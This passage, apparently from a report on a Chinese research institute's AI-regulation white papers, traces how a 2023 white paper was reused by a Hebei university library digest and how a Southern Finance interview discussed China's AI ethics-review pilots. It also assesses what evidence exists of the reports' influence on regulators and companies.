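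The narrower rules affect companies more directly. Rules on labelling generated content took effect in September 2025, on ethics reviews in March 2026 and on AI companions in July 2026. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those with missing filings, poor content review or unlabelled output. A developer that had taken "development first" to mean that supervision would be light would have been poorly prepared for the campaign.

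## Later reports and their use in China, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 white paper is the institute's last known report. The institute may have published others since, but it has no known report on the labelling, ethics-review or AI-companion rules that took effect in 2025 and 2026.

### A library's selection

In January 2025 the library of Hebei Finance University devoted the 97th issue of its research digest to generative AI and included the institute's 2023 white paper. The issue also included other Chinese reports, two of which have 2024 in their titles.

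The entry consists of an introductory paragraph, the titles of the four parts, a link and an attachment, with no publication date, method or figures. The introduction starts with the coining of the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956, says that large-scale commercial use was slow to follow, and describes generative AI as a boost for the field. It then presents the white paper as a source of useful ideas for balancing development and safety. This sounds like the publisher's own blurb, and the library probably copied it, since the library's entry for a report by the consultancies Frost & Sullivan and LeadLeo even includes the firms' warning against reproducing the contents without written permission.

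The issue lists nine reports, and the white paper is the only one mainly about regulation. China's internet registry surveys the industry, its investors and its users, while Accenture, Deloitte, McKinsey and the World Economic Forum write about productivity, jobs and business adoption. Someone at the library may therefore have looked for a report on governance and chosen this one. But the issue was not edited very carefully. Its policy section includes a document on IPv6, a standard for internet addresses, although the issue is about generative AI, and the sources named in the preface for that section don't match the documents listed there.

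By then the white paper was about 18 months old, and the entry includes no warning about its age. The white paper describes the EU's AI Act from the June 2023 draft, although the EU had adopted the final Act in 2024. The digest did include newer material, such as a mention of the national AI safety governance framework of September 2024 in its entry for the internet registry's report.

On copyright, the digest also reprints a December 2024 article from 中国新闻出版广电报, a newspaper for the publishing and broadcasting trades. Like the white paper, the article divides the risk between training data and output, but it also assigns duties to each company in the chain. It says model developers should make sure their data are lawful and disclose what they trained on. A company closely involved in generating content should check it strictly, while one that merely transmits content could still rely on the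 "safe harbour" rule, which limits an intermediary's liability for what others post. These distinctions are more useful to a company building a product on someone else's model than a general warning that output may infringe.

The white paper's entry links to the "mall" section of the mobile site of 21st Century Business Herald, the institute's sister newspaper, so the newspaper may have offered the white paper through an online shop. If it charged for copies, sales would be one source of income from the institute's work, but the link doesn't show a price, and Guantao had put the five instalments on its own website.

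### Southern Finance's interview on ethics reviews

In 2026 Southern Finance, the institute's parent group, interviewed Zeng Tieyong about a new Chinese pilot programme for reviewing the ethics of AI. Zeng directs the Center for Mathematical Artificial Intelligence at Beijing Normal-Hong Kong Baptist University. China Daily published excerpts in English, with a note that the views were not necessarily its own, and the World Internet Conference carried them on its website. The excerpts appeared in late March or later. The interview is the group's journalism, and the excerpts don't mention the institute. The interview deals with ethics, which the white paper's instalments left out.

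The pilot will begin in provincial-level regions that already have national pilot zones for AI innovation and application. Zeng says ethics governance is meant to settle which research and commercial uses the state encourages and which it forbids. Clear limits should reduce risks such as privacy breaches, threats to financial security and uncertainty over who is responsible for an algorithm, while leaving companies free to innovate within those limits. Zeng sees the programme as a move from broad principles to rules for particular settings, starting in sectors close to daily life, with methods that other regions could later copy.

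This is close to the white paper's "development first" position. The argument depends on how the reviews work, because a clear rule gives little freedom to a company that waits months to learn whether its product complies. In the excerpts, Zeng doesn't explain who will carry out the reviews, how long they will take or what happens to a project that fails.

Much of the rest is about China's position in the AI race. Zeng thinks talent and hardware matter more than governance for catching up. He names high-performance chips and lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, as the main bottlenecks. The white paper had similarly predicted a chip shortage in 2023. He thinks China has plenty of engineers but lacks a small group of world-class pioneers. He is encouraged by electric cars, where Chinese companies bypassed older technological barriers, but doesn't identify a comparable way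 around the shortage of advanced chips.

The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Its founders include China's internet registry, the national computer emergency response centre, Alibaba and Tencent. Southern Finance's journalism can therefore reach English-speaking readers through a body with close ties to the Chinese state and industry, but no similar channel is known for the institute's reports.

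### How far the reports have travelled

Guantao's publication of the white paper is the weakest evidence of use, because the law firm co-wrote it. The library's selection is stronger evidence, because the library had no apparent stake in the report. But it shows only that someone there found the white paper and thought it relevant, not that any student or researcher read it.

No unrelated news outlet is known to have reprinted either report. China Daily's excerpts don't count, because they come from the parent group's interview. Reprints by unrelated media would be somewhat better evidence, since an editor would have judged the material worth the space. Reprints of the 2021 report should be fairly easy to trace, because they must credit the institute by its full name. But the library credited the white paper to the institute under its shorter name, so a search for the full name alone would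 miss some uses.

It is unclear whether scholars, officials or courts have cited the reports. Citations by scholars would show that specialists had found something in them to use or dispute, and citations by officials or courts would be stronger evidence of the reports' use.

Both reports came out after the rules they explain, so neither can have shaped those rules. Any influence on regulators would have to appear in later rules or in enforcement. An official from a standards body helped with the 2021 report, so the institute did have contact with people close to rule-making. This shows that the institute received expert help, but not that its advice reached regulators.

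The institute's influence on companies would be hard to detect even with access to their internal documents. A company that added a separate consent screen for face recognition in late 2021 may have followed the institute's advice, but the PIPL required separate consent anyway. A company that used the white paper's risk formula could have taken it directly from NIST. Stronger evidence would be a company policy that listed the white paper's six modules for responding to risk in the same wording. The company would probably have taken them from the white paper, though it might still not have carried them out.
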